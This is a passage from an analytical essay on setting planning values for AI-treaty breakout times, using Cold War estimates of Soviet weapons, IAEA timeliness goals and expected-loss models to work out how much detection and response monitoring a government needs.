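A probability distribution would not necessarily have saved them. Suppose they had treated mid-1950 as a 5th percentile instead of a limit. A lognormal with a 5th percentile of 12 months and a median of 48 gives the bomb about a 1 in 12,000 chance of arriving within two months. To do better, they would have needed to give real weight to a second model, in which the Soviets had plenty of uranium and knew the American design well. Researchers at RAND later found such a model quite natural. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* quotes their view that Americans "should perhaps have been surprised that it took them so long".

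It was also hard to hold anyone accountable for the estimate. The director of the CIA, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly right when measured from the earliest possible date. The committee's chairman read out the most probable date, which was almost four years off. Neither date had a probability attached, so both men could claim to be quoting the estimate correctly.

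### The missile gap

Soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American analysts made the opposite error. Before the launch, they had expected the first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, to enter service in 1960 or 1961, and this was about right. Afterwards, they changed the date to 1958 or 1959 and began to forecast a large force. Garthoff attributes the exaggeration to a lack of information combined with assumptions that leaned towards the worst case because that seemed more prudent.

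The table sets some of the forecasts of the period beside the actual numbers, all from Garthoff:

| Soviet weapon | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers (1955–57 forecasts) | 700–800 | No more than 150 |
| Refuelling aircraft by 1959 (1954 forecast) | 850 | About 70 |
| ICBMs by mid-1961 (December 1957 forecast) | Up to 500 | 4 |
| ICBMs by mid-1964 (Air Force forecast, December 1960) | Up to 950 | 209 |
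| Medium bombers by 1958 (1954–57 forecasts) | About 700 | More than twice that by 1960 |
| Medium- and intermediate-range missiles (1960 forecasts) | 250 | 709 |

The estimates in the last two rows are too low. While the analysts exaggerated the weapons that could reach the United States, they underestimated the ones aimed at Europe and Asia because they assumed that Soviet planners shared their own interest in intercontinental war. A worst-case estimate covers only the kinds of threat that analysts consider. Similarly, a planner who prepares for the largest plausible number of hidden chips can still overlook the theft of a finished AI system.

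The missile estimates also undermine the idea that a worst case is hard to manipulate, because an agency can decide which cases are credible enough to count. The Army and Navy consistently gave lower numbers than the CIA, and the Air Force gave much higher ones. Garthoff notes that the services' intelligence chiefs were keenly interested in anything that affected their own programmes, and the Air Force flew America's bombers. When the Soviets stopped testing their ICBM for a long period in 1958 and 1959, the Air Force argued that the missile must be working and that deployment had begun. The CIA, the Army and the Navy correctly suspected that something was wrong with it.

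In 1961, satellite photographs led analysts to cut their forecast for mid-1963 from as many as 700 launchers to between 75 and 125, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*.

It's hard to say how much harm the exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile strength did. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, but the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that the estimates contributed to the missile-gap crisis without causing it, and Garthoff finds their effect on American defence programmes difficult to judge. The clearest harm was that the government misjudged the danger. In December 1960, the Air Force warned that a critical 24 months had begun, in which the Soviets might sense an advantage and force the United States to back down. The Cuban missile crisis came within that period, but by Garthoff's account it stemmed from Soviet weakness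 in long-range weapons, and the Soviets backed down.

Garthoff objects more broadly that "over insurance" treats the threat as fixed. The Soviets were partly reacting to American forces, which American estimates had helped to shape, so an exaggerated estimate could bring about some of the threat it described. An AI agreement has the same problem. A government that expects a breakout within two months will want to keep its own AI programme ready to restart at once, and a rival that notices this has a reason to prepare a breakout.

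### How pessimism compounds

A worst case usually comes from a calculation, and the natural way to get one is to set every input to a pessimistic value. In the running example, breakout time depends on four independent inputs, each with a log standard deviation of 0.35. Suppose the analysts set each input at the 10th percentile of its effect on breakout time, which sounds like a moderate degree of caution. Each one then multiplies the breakout time by $e^{-1.28 \times 0.35}$, or about 0.64. Together they give

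$$12 \times e^{-4 \times 1.28 \times 0.35} \approx 2.0 \text{ months}.$$

The 10th percentile of the whole distribution is 4.9 months. Two months is near the 0.5th percentile, so about one attempt in 200 would take two months or less. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes compounded conservatism in risk estimates generally, where it is also called "creeping safety".

For $n$ independent inputs of equal spread, the result lies $1.28\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations below the middle. It therefore depends on how finely the analysts have divided the problem. The following figures all describe the same distribution, with a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.7:

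| Number of inputs, each at its 10th percentile | "Worst case" | Chance of a faster breakout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 months | 10% |
| 2 | 3.4 months | 3.5% |
| 4 | 2.0 months | 0.5% |
| 9 | 0.8 months | 0.006% |

Splitting "research speed" into chips, staff, algorithms and data, and giving each a worst-case value, makes the rival look more dangerous even though the analyst has learned nothing new about it. For the four inputs together to give the true 10th percentile, the analyst would have to set each at about its 26th percentile.

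Correlation makes the two-month figure less extreme. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, the distribution is wider, and two months is around its 5th percentile. If all four inputs always move together, two months is the 10th percentile. The analysts can locate their figure by running the simulation and counting how many results are faster. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) similarly compares the caution in the inputs with the caution in the result.

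### Choosing a percentile from the costs

Defenders of worst-case figures are right that some errors are worse than others. A planner can account for this directly by weighing how bad each error would be when choosing a *planning value*, the single breakout time that the treaty is designed for.

A planner who overestimates the rival's breakout time may respond too late. An underestimate can lead the planner to demand more intrusive monitoring than the treaty needs, which the rival may refuse, leaving no agreement. It can also make the government feel that it has no time to check ambiguous evidence, and so turn a false alarm into a crisis.

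Let $c_{\text{late}}$ be the cost of each month by which breakout comes sooner than planned, and $c_{\text{early}}$ the cost of each month by which it comes later than planned. Suppose the planner considers making the planning value slightly longer. With probability $p$, breakout is faster than the current planning value, and the change adds to the cost at the rate $c_{\text{late}}$. With probability $1-p$, breakout is slower, and the change saves money and friction at the rate $c_{\text{early}}$. Lengthening the planning value pays until the two balance:

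$$p\,c_{\text{late}} = (1-p)\,c_{\text{early}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{c_{\text{early}}}{c_{\text{early}} + c_{\text{late}}}.$$

The best planning value is therefore the percentile at which the chance of a faster breakout equals $p$. The economist Clive Granger solved the problem of forecasting under unequal linear costs in 1969, as *Price Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* recounts. If the two costs are equal, the best choice is the median. For the running example, the rule gives:

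| Cost of a month too late, relative to a month too early | Percentile | Planning value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50th | 12 months |
| 9 to 1 | 10th | 4.9 months |
| 19 to 1 | 5th | 3.8 months |
| About 190 to 1 | 0.5th | 2.0 months |

A rough ratio is enough, because moving from 9:1 to 19:1 shortens the planning value by only about a month. The planner can find one by asking officials how many months of needlessly strict monitoring they would accept to avoid a response that comes one month late.

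The rule also works backwards, giving the ratio that a planning figure implies. A government that plans for a breakout in four months, whatever its reasons, is acting as if lateness were about 16 times as bad as excessive strictness. If it plans for the compounded figure of two months, the ratio is 190. Officials might defend either ratio, but they should know which one they are using.

When estimating the ratio, the planner has to weight the harm from a late response by the probability that the rival attempts a breakout. A late response does harm only if there is an attempt, whereas strict monitoring is a burden every year. If the probability of an attempt is 5 percent, a month of lateness during an attempt has to be 180 times as bad as a month of excessive strictness to justify a ratio of 9:1.

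The gap between the median and the lower planning value depends on the spread of the distribution as well as the costs of error. With a median of 12 months and a cost ratio of 9:1, the best planning value is 6.3 months if the log standard deviation is 0.5, 4.9 if it is 0.7, and 3.3 if it is 1.0. A fixed safety margin, such as "take the best estimate and subtract six months", is therefore too large for a well-understood rival and too small for a poorly understood one. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* makes the general point that the best amount of bias changes with the uncertainty.

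If a month of excessive strictness counts as one unit of loss and a month of excessive leniency as nine, the expected loss is 26 units if the planner uses the median, 11.7 at the 10th percentile and 13.4 at two months. On these assumptions, being far too cautious raises the expected loss only about 15 percent above that of the best choice, while ignoring the difference in severity between the two errors more than doubles it. This is the best argument for a worst-case figure, because a planner who can't estimate percentiles at all would do better with two months than with twelve.

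However, the calculation assumes that each extra month of excessive strictness does the same harm as the last, which probably understates the harm from very short planning values. Inspectors might visit twice as often for twice the money, but they can't be in every building in a country all the time. If a response takes two months, a planning value of two months leaves no time for detection, so no agreement could meet it. Being too cautious then also means losing whatever the agreement would have been worth.

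### When any delay is a disaster

A linear loss function also implies that a response two months late is twice as bad as one a month late. This is reasonable if breakout means overtaking, since the rival's lead then grows month by month. If breakout means a system that could destroy humanity, a response one day late may be as useless as one a year late. The planner then needs a different rule, because the full loss occurs as soon as the response is late.

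Suppose detection and response together take exactly as long as the planning value, and any miss is as bad as 50 months of excessive strictness. Lengthening the planning value from two months to three raises the miss probability by 1.9 percentage points. That added risk is as bad as 0.9 months of excessive strictness, slightly less than the one month the change avoids. Lengthening it from three months to four adds another 3.4 points, which is as bad as 1.7 months and outweighs the month avoided. The best planning value is about 2.6 months.

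For a loss $K$, the planner stops lengthening the planning value when

$$\frac{f(x)}{1-F(x)} = \frac{c_{\text{early}}}{K},$$

where $F(x)$ is the chance of breakout within $x$ months and $f(x)$ is the rate at which that chance is rising. The left side is the *hazard rate*, the chance that breakout comes in the next short interval, given that it hasn't come yet. What matters under a cliff is therefore how quickly the risk rises around the planning value. If the rival can't install its chips and train a system in less than three months, the risk below three months is zero, and the planner loses nothing by going up to that point.

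Larger stakes make this rule harder to use. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 months of excessive strictness, the best planning value in the running example falls to about one month. That value depends on the short tail, the least reliable part of the lognormal curve. A planner might do better to block the fastest routes, for instance by protecting the leading system against theft, than to demand a response in four weeks. Some decision theorists would instead recommend minimax, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but somebody must still decide which outcomes are possible.

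### Keeping the caution out of the estimate

The percentile rule already includes caution. If the analysts have added more, the planner needs to know how much so that it can be removed.

The 1949 estimate gave no such figure. In a cover note, R. Gordon Arneson of the State Department explained that the estimate also served military planners, who "place a premium on being safe" and therefore assumed that the Soviets would solve their remaining problems reasonably quickly. A reader could tell that the mid-1950 date included some caution, but not whether caution had moved it by three months or two years. Even with that caution, the date was too late, because the Soviets tested their first bomb before then.

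The argument over who should supply the caution goes back at least to December 1947, when analysts wrote that a Soviet bomb was doubtful before 1953 and almost impossible before 1951. A military intelligence chief objected that this optimistic finding would lull readers into a false sense of security and give them no reason to act. Northrup and Rock, who later wrote a classified account of how the United States detected the first Soviet test, comment that the intelligence agencies had not yet accepted that providing an "incentive to action" wasn't their job. The chief was right to fear complacency, and the finding was badly wrong. But he objected to the estimate's effect on readers, not its evidence, so he gave the analysts no reason to expect the bomb sooner.

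Other officials took precautions without changing the estimate. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, wanted the United States to be able to detect a foreign nuclear test in case the analysts were wrong. In September 1947, the Army's chief of staff, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the job to the air force. By the spring of 1949, according to Burr, aircraft carrying filters for radioactive dust were flying routinely, about a year before the earliest date in the estimate. One of them picked up traces of the Soviet test on 3 September. The government had paid for protection against an event that its analysts considered almost impossible.

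Another reason to keep the two apart is that different decisions call for different amounts of caution. A ratio of 9:1 may be sensible for deciding how often to inspect. But if the same government is deciding whether to bomb a suspicious building now or spend another month finding out what is inside, assuming too little time could start an unnecessary war, and the right ratio may be closer to 1:1. Officials who have the whole distribution can use the 10th percentile for the first decision and something near the median for the second, while those who have only a cautious figure will use it for both.

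Deliberate caution also makes the estimate impossible to test. If an office keeps overestimating how fast a rival will progress, a planner can't tell from the errors whether the analysts misunderstand the rival or are shading their numbers to be safe. A misunderstanding calls for better analysis, while shading calls for a conversation about who should decide how cautious to be. Garthoff thinks Cold War analysts took over a decision that belonged to policymakers, which was whether the United States should prepare for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. Nobody ever asked that question directly, and the analysts partly answered it themselves by hedging.

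### What analysts stand to lose

Analysts may skew their estimates to protect themselves as well as the country. After the Soviet test, one senator called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate" and complained that the country had lacked an adequate intelligence organisation. The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which had produced the forecasts, ceased to exist in late 1950. Its reputation was already poor for other reasons, but Steury writes that its misjudgment of the Soviet bomb was the main specific failure its critics cited.

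An analyst who predicts a threat too early runs much less risk than one who predicts it too late. Between 1946 and 1952, a series of American estimates described what the Soviets could do in a worst-case attack, usually one and a half to two years ahead. Garthoff observes that the date of the projected attack kept receding. No single day ever proved such a forecast wrong. Under an AI agreement, an analyst who warned of a four-month breakout that never came could also say that the treaty had deterred it.

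Analysts therefore have their own loss function, in which they may lose their jobs over a late warning but risk very little with an early one. The events of 1950 fit this account. The CIA had been too slow to expect the first Soviet bomb the year before. In April 1950, it judged that even a stockpile of 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead the Soviets to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, and within two months the agency gave way under pressure. In August, a CIA memorandum credited the Soviets with 25 available bombs, although they had no stockpile of ready weapons. The outbreak of war in Korea that June had also caused widespread alarm, so fear of blame only partly explains the change.

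Analysts can also face pressure to understate a threat. From 1963 to 1968, American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were consistently too low. Analysts may have been overcorrecting after the embarrassment of the missile gap, though this is a guess about their motives. An office whose government has staked its reputation on a treaty might likewise find it safer to report a long breakout time than a short one.

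The effect on a treaty can be large. Suppose the government's true cost ratio is 9:1, but the analysts, thinking of their careers, behave as if it were 19:1. They report 3.8 months as their best estimate. The planner mistakes this for a median, assumes the usual spread, and applies the government's ratio, which gives a planning value of about 1.5 months. Fewer than two attempts in a thousand would be that fast, though the analysts and the planner each acted in a way that would seem reasonable to them.

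If the office has a record of past forecasts, the planner can use the percentile rule to estimate the office's private ratio. Suppose the office calls its figures medians, but the actual times have been shorter than those figures in only 20 percent of cases. Its analysts are behaving as if a late warning were four times as bad as an early one, and their "median" is a 20th percentile. With the running example's spread, the planner would multiply the figure by 1.8 to recover the true median. An office that forecasts honestly but misjudges the rival could produce the same record, so the planner should ask the analysts how they chose their figures before making the correction.

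## Turning the distribution into detection and response times

Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades to deadlines derived from a kind of breakout estimate. The IAEA begins with *conversion time*, which is how long a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into finished metal parts for a bomb. From that it derives *timeliness goals*, its targets for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2001 gives these figures, where HEU is highly enriched uranium:

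| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of plutonium or HEU | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The conversion times are based on worst-case assumptions about the state's preparations: every plant it needs already exists, its engineers have practised with dummy parts, and it has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Under those assumptions, detection time should roughly equal conversion time, according to the glossary. The IAEA may accept longer detection times in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

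A detection deadline also needs a probability of meeting it, because no inspection catches everything. When the IAEA checks a plant's material against its accounts, it plans its sampling for either a "high" detection probability of 90 percent or a "low" one of 20 percent. It usually limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent. If the chance of detection were the same every day, a 90 percent chance of detection within a month would mean an average wait of 13 days, while a 20 percent chance would mean four and a half months, about ten times as long.

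According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, an advisory group of safeguards experts proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements. Cochran accepts the conversion time for metal, since he calculates that Los Alamos needed nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb. But he finds it puzzling that the detection goal for the same material is a month, because a state could finish the conversion before inspectors met that goal.

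He also thinks that both the ten days and the month are far too short for diplomacy. After a detection, IAEA staff have to write a report for the agency's Board of Governors, which then has to report to the UN Security Council, and a state could finish its bomb parts first. The IAEA's rule matches detection time to conversion time, which leaves no time to respond, so even detection on schedule would come too late to stop the first bomb. The prospect of exposure might still discourage a state from trying.

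Cochran adds that limited resources and resistance from member countries keep actual inspections less frequent than the goals imply. More frequent inspections would hardly help at some plants, because a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel can't measure its throughput to better than about 0.5 to 1 percent. In a large commercial plant, that error could hide one bomb's worth of plutonium in about a month. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2017), found that the timeliness goals still applied but that the agency's annual report no longer showed whether inspectors met them, which makes the inspectors' performance hard for outsiders to check.

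The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary redefines detection time as an estimate of the time *available* to detect a step towards a bomb. It also describes targets tailored to each state, such as a required probability of detecting a diversion within a given period. An AI treaty could use such targets if the planner first subtracts the time the response will take.

### The chance of being too late

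An agreement fails if detection time plus response time exceeds the rival's breakout time, just as a beam breaks if the load on it exceeds its strength. Structural engineers don't know the load or the strength exactly, but they can describe each as a distribution and calculate the chance that a randomly drawn load exceeds a randomly drawn strength. The same calculation gives the chance that an agreement fails.

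The older engineering practice was to demand a safety factor, a fixed ratio of typical strength to typical load. The trouble is that the same ratio can go with very different risks. In the running example, breakout time is lognormal with a median of 12 months and a log standard deviation of 0.7. Suppose that detection and response typically take 5 months in total, which gives a safety factor of 2.4. If they always take exactly 5 months, the miss probability is 11 percent. If the total is itself lognormal with a median of 5 months and a log standard deviation of 0.5, the miss probability is

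$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\ln(12/5)}{\sqrt{0.7^2+0.5^2}}\right) \approx 15\%,$$

where $\Phi$ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. Uncertainty about the response counts just as much in this formula as uncertainty about the rival.

Detection times probably don't follow a lognormal, though, because a tip-off could come in the first week or never. Gan instead assumes that discoveries occur at random at a constant rate of $m$ per month, so a programme that is still secret is as likely to be discovered in its tenth month as in its first. The average detection time is then $1/m$ months, and the chance that nobody has found anything after $t$ months is $e^{-mt}$.

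If the response takes $r$ months and breakout takes $T$, a finding has to arrive within the detection window of $T-r$ months. The chance that it doesn't is $e^{-m(T-r)}$. If $T$ is shorter than $r$, the response comes too late even if the finding arrives on the first day, so the chance of a miss is 1. Since $T$ is uncertain, the planner averages over its distribution $f(T)$:

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \int_0^r f(T)\,dT + \int_r^\infty e^{-m(T-r)}f(T)\,dT.$$

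This integral has no closed-form solution for a lognormal, but a planner can estimate the miss probability from a Monte Carlo simulation by calculating the chance of a miss for each of the 10,000 simulated breakout times and averaging the results.

### Three monitoring designs

Suppose a government needs two months to respond. Its officials also have to choose what miss probability to tolerate, and they choose 10 percent. The planner then has to work out how often findings must arrive.

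The quick method is to treat the 12-month median as the breakout time. That leaves a detection window of 10 months, and solving $e^{-10m}=0.1$ gives an average detection time of 4.3 months. A second method, which looks more careful, is to use the 5th percentile, 3.8 months. That leaves a window of only 1.8 months and gives an average detection time of 0.8 months. The third method is to put the whole distribution into the formula and adjust $m$ until the result is 10 percent.

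| Planned on | Average detection time | Chance of discovery in any month | Actual miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 12 months | 4.3 months | 21% | 19% |
| Whole distribution | 2.5 months | 33% | 10% |
| 5th percentile, 3.8 months | 0.8 months | 72% | 2% |

Planning on the median makes the risk of a miss nearly double what the government said it would accept, because a fast breakout raises that risk more than a slow one lowers it. Suppose the breakout is equally likely to take 6 months or 24, half or twice the median. With findings every 4.3 months on average, the chance of a miss is 40 percent in the first case and 0.6 percent in the second. The average is 20 percent, compared with 10 percent for a breakout that takes 12 months. The chance of a miss can't fall below zero, so an attempt that lasts for years can't make up for one that finishes in a few months. Over nine-tenths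 of the misses under this design come from attempts faster than the median.

The planner who uses the 5th percentile makes the opposite mistake and counts caution twice. The 10 percent tolerance already allows for some failures, but this planner applies it to an attempt so fast that only one rival in twenty could match it. The resulting system needs more than three times as many findings a month as the target requires. If the cost and intrusiveness of inspections rise in proportion to the rate of findings, this design could cause an otherwise workable treaty to fail.

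A planner who wants a single planning value could use 7.8 months, the 27th percentile, because it happens to give the right answer here. A longer response time or a stricter target would change the value, and the planner would have to do the full calculation to find the new one.

A treaty should express the detection requirement as a one-in-three chance of discovering a violation in any month, not as a promise to detect violations within the 2.5-month average. If the chance of detection stays constant over time, more than a third of violations go undetected for longer than the average, and one in ten takes more than 5.8 months to detect. Inspectors can test the monthly chance with exercises in which a cooperating company hides something from them. If detection always took the same length of time, 2.9 months would be short enough, because adding the two-month response brings the total to the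 10th percentile of breakout time.

The design depends on an accurate distribution. If the analysts' ranges are too narrow and the log standard deviation should have been 1.0, as in the earlier correction for past overconfidence, the miss probability with findings every 2.5 months would be 16 percent.

### What monitoring can't fix

The first integral in the formula doesn't contain $m$. It is the chance that breakout takes less time than the response, and no amount of inspection reduces it. For the running example, with a 10 percent target:

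| Response time | Miss probability with instant detection | Average detection time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Under 0.1% | 3.3 months |
| 2 months | 0.5% | 2.5 months |
| 3 months | 2% | 1.7 months |
| 4 months | 6% | 0.8 months |
| 6 months | 16% | Impossible |

The response has to take less time than the breakout percentile that matches the target, which here is the 10th percentile, 4.9 months. A government that needs six months to respond can't meet the target even if it learns of every violation on the day the violation begins. A planner should check this before spending anything on inspection.

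Even above that limit, a slow response makes monitoring expensive. With a four-month response, findings have to arrive three times as often as with a two-month response. If a government could cut its response time from four months to two by agreeing in advance on sanctions or on who has the authority to act, it would get the same protection with findings arriving a third as often. That is probably cheaper than tripling the number of inspectors, and it doesn't require the rival's agreement.

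Shortening the response helps less when it is already quick. If governments respond in two months and inspectors find violations every 2.5 months on average, cutting the response to one month lowers the miss probability from 10 percent to about 7. Inspectors could achieve the same reduction by finding violations about a third more often, every 1.9 months on average, so the choice between the two depends on what each costs. Planners should work on the response first if their governments take four months or more to act, and should put nearly everything into detection if their governments can act within a month.

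However, fast responses are dangerous if the finding is wrong. Gan's model has no false alarms, but real inspections do. One monthly check at one site, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, would produce about six false alarms in ten years. A government that has prepared to restart its AI programme or strike a data centre within days has little time to discover that a suspicious reading came from a broken meter. Some of the response time in the table is useful because people spend it checking the finding. It makes sense to have reversible measures, such as sanctions, ready for immediate use and to keep a longer delay before irreversible ones. The planner then has to calculate the miss probability for whichever measure would stop the breakout.

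### Deterrence takes less than assurance

The calculation so far covers what happens once a rival cheats. A government may care more about deterring cheating, which can take much less monitoring.

Gan gives an example in which the rival values continued compliance at 2.5 units, a successful breakout at 3.2, and the open race that follows if it gets caught in time at 1.0. If the chance of getting caught in time is $p$, cheating is worth $1.0p + 3.2(1-p)$ on average, which is less than compliance when $p$ is above 32 percent. With a 12-month detection window, findings need to arrive only every 31 months on average to reach that threshold.

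But if the rival did cheat, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent with the same 12-month window would require an average detection time of 5.2 months, or six times as many findings. Gan also makes this distinction, describing deterrence as a matter of incentives, and says he chose the payoffs for illustration. A rival that expected a breakout to bring it lasting dominance would be deterred only by a much higher chance of getting caught.

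Gan's example also uses a known breakout time, so it doesn't show one way that uncertainty weakens deterrence. If the rival could break out in 6 months instead of 12, and knew it, the same monitoring would give only a 17 percent chance of timely detection. Cheating would be worth 2.8 units, more than compliance, so the rival would cheat. Monitoring designed to deter the median rival therefore fails against a fast one. If the running example's distribution described the possible rivals and all of them had Gan's payoffs, the half with breakout times under 12 months would gain by cheating. Their attempts would succeed about 79 percent of the time, even if the response to detection were instant.

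The IAEA has never quantified deterrence. In its 2022 glossary, it calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" but expects it to rise with the agency's ability to detect violations. It also lists a separate purpose for safeguards, which is to assure other countries that a state is keeping its commitments. In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) reported that many member states were shifting their emphasis from deterring diversion through early detection to assurance that no diversion had happened. They also reported that views varied widely on how timely safeguards need to be.

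Assurance also requires much better detection than deterrence does. Suppose analysts think there is a 5 percent chance that the rival began cheating a year ago, and inspectors have found nothing since. If inspectors had only a 32 percent chance of discovering cheating in that year, finding nothing should lower the analysts' estimate to about 3.5 percent. If they had a 90 percent chance, the estimate should fall to about 0.5 percent. With the weaker system, the rival may have been deterred, but a year without findings gives the government little reassurance. A government that can't verify whether deterrence is working would do well to plan around the chance that inspectors miss cheating, and treat any deterrence as extra protection.

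### When the rate isn't constant

The constant rate makes the mathematics easy and is a fair approximation for some sources of information, such as chance tip-offs. Inspections follow a timetable, but this makes little difference to the miss probability in the running example. Suppose inspectors visit every 2.5 months and always recognise a violation, the rival starts just after a visit, and the response takes two months. The miss probability is then 8 percent, close to the 10 percent for random findings that come every 2.5 months on average. If inspectors have only a 50 percent chance of recognising the violation at each visit, the miss probability is 22 percent, about the same as for random findings that come every 5 months on average.

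The miss probability depends much more on whether a failed inspection makes the next one likely to fail too. The 22 percent figure is calculated by treating each visit as an independent chance to find the violation. But if inspectors miss a violation because they don't know the building exists, they will miss it again next time. If half of all violations are of this kind and visits always catch the other half, the miss probability is 54 percent, even though the first visit is as likely to succeed as before.

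A hidden data centre could easily stay undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection methods can't fully rule out even a hidden facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents, although concealing one that large would be difficult. They put a rough upper limit of a million chips on the largest hidden cluster, based on the number of chips that nobody can trace. If there is a 5 percent chance that nobody would ever find the rival's programme, findings in the remaining cases have to arrive every 1.5 months instead of every 2.5 to meet the 10 percent target. If the chance is 10 percent, the target is out of reach. This chance adds to the minimum risk set by the response time, and it is harder to estimate because the evidence for it would be violations that nobody has found.

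The best protection is to have several sources that don't fail for the same reason. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips;
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips;
- sensors that measure quantities such as power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
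- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

The detection rates of independent sources add together. If each of the six would take 15 months on average to expose a violation, together they would take 2.5 months on average, as the running example requires. This is encouraging because none of the six has to be especially good.

But nobody can attach a sensor or an intercept to a data centre they don't know about, and a state that has diverted chips may be able to disable their security features. A secret site might therefore be detectable only through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. With those three alone, detection would take 5 months on average, and the miss probability would rise to 22 percent. Baker and colleagues rate the effectiveness of all three as unclear, because it depends on factors such as how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

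The rate would probably also be low when an agreement begins. Methods based on people need little preparation, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade technical methods until research has advanced substantially. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly find that physical inspections could start immediately, whereas most other approaches need years of development. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors could then detect some violations when chips are missing at the next count, even if they never find the data centre.

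Instead of assuming a constant rate, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) lets the probability of detecting a secret nuclear programme change with the balance of technology. The idea suits AI, but the paper misapplies a safeguards figure when calibrating it. It takes the IAEA's 90 percent to imply that inspectors would miss about 10 percent of undeclared enrichment. In the 2001 glossary, the 90 percent is a value that the IAEA chooses when planning how many items to sample from a plant's material accounts. It isn't a measured success rate and has little to do with finding undeclared plants, so it is a poor basis for estimating how often hidden data centres would be detected.

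A constant rate also implies that a finding could arrive and convince a government on the first day. If persuading ministers always takes at least a month, the effect is the same as adding a month to the response time. The allowed average wait for the first evidence then falls from 2.5 months to 1.7.

Finally, the formula assumes that fast programmes are as hard to find as slow ones. They may well be easier to find, because a programme with more chips and staff uses more electricity and has more potential whistleblowers. Suppose findings arrive every 2.5 months for a 12-month breakout, and halving the breakout time doubles that rate. The miss probability then falls from 10 percent to 4 percent. But a rival with an excellent intelligence service might both steal the ideas that speed up its programme and conceal the work. If halving the breakout time halves the rate of findings, the miss probability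 rises to 17 percent. The analysts' views on how breakout time and the rate of findings are linked therefore matter about as much as the inspection budget, and they belong in the same simulation as the links between the inputs to breakout time.

The rival can also choose how big its programme is. On Gan's square-root assumption, a programme with a quarter of the chips takes about twice as long. If the rate of findings is proportional to the number of chips, the smaller programme produces half as many findings in total, on average. Suppose the larger programme takes 12 months and produces a finding every 2.5 months on average, and a response takes two months. It would escape timely detection about 2 percent of the time, while the smaller, 24-month programme would escape about 11 percent of the time, so a patient rival would choose the smaller one. If the rate falls only with the square root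 of the number of chips, this advantage disappears. Nobody has measured which assumption about the rate is closer to the truth, so inspectors should find out how well they can detect small sites before they treat a long breakout time as safe.

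## Choosing how much protection to buy

The calculations in the previous section started from a tolerated miss probability of 10 percent, a figure the officials simply chose. More monitoring would lower that probability, but it costs money, exposes secrets and may drive the rival away from the agreement. A government therefore has to decide how much monitoring is enough. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choices like this, and governments that apply different rules to the same facts can reach opposite answers.

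An invented example shows how this happens. A government can buy light, medium or heavy monitoring, which would expose a violation after an average of 4.3, 2.6 or 0.8 months. These options are close to the three designs worked out earlier. Their burden over the life of the agreement, counting both money and friction with the rival, is 2, 4 or 30 units. A response takes two months, and a late one causes a loss of 100 units. Breakout could take 4, 12 or 30 months.

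The chance of a late response follows from the earlier formula for findings that arrive at random. With light monitoring and a 4-month breakout, it is $e^{-2/4.3}$, or 63 percent. The expected total is then 2 units for the monitoring plus 63 for the risk of a late response, or 65. The table gives all the totals, rounded to whole units, for a rival that attempts a breakout:

| Monitoring | Price | Breakout in 4 months | Breakout in 12 months | Breakout in 30 months |
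|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 2 | 65 | 12 | 2 |
| Medium | 4 | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| Heavy | 30 | 38 | 30 | 30 |

According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026), decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. That principle doesn't rule out any level of monitoring here, because each is the cheapest in one column.

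### Five rules and what they need

| Rule | The planner chooses the option with | The planner has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The lowest average cost | A probability for each case |
| Minimax | The lowest cost in its worst case | A list of cases |
| Minimax regret | The smallest maximum gap from the best option in each case | A list of cases and a full list of options |
| Maxmin expected utility | The lowest average cost under the least favourable distribution | A set of distributions |
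| Cap on miss probability | The lowest price among those that meet the cap | A distribution and a tolerated chance |

To apply the expected cost rule, suppose the analysts give the three breakout times probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. Light monitoring then costs 0.2 × 65 + 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 2, or about 21 units on average. Medium costs about 14 and heavy about 32, so the government buys medium.

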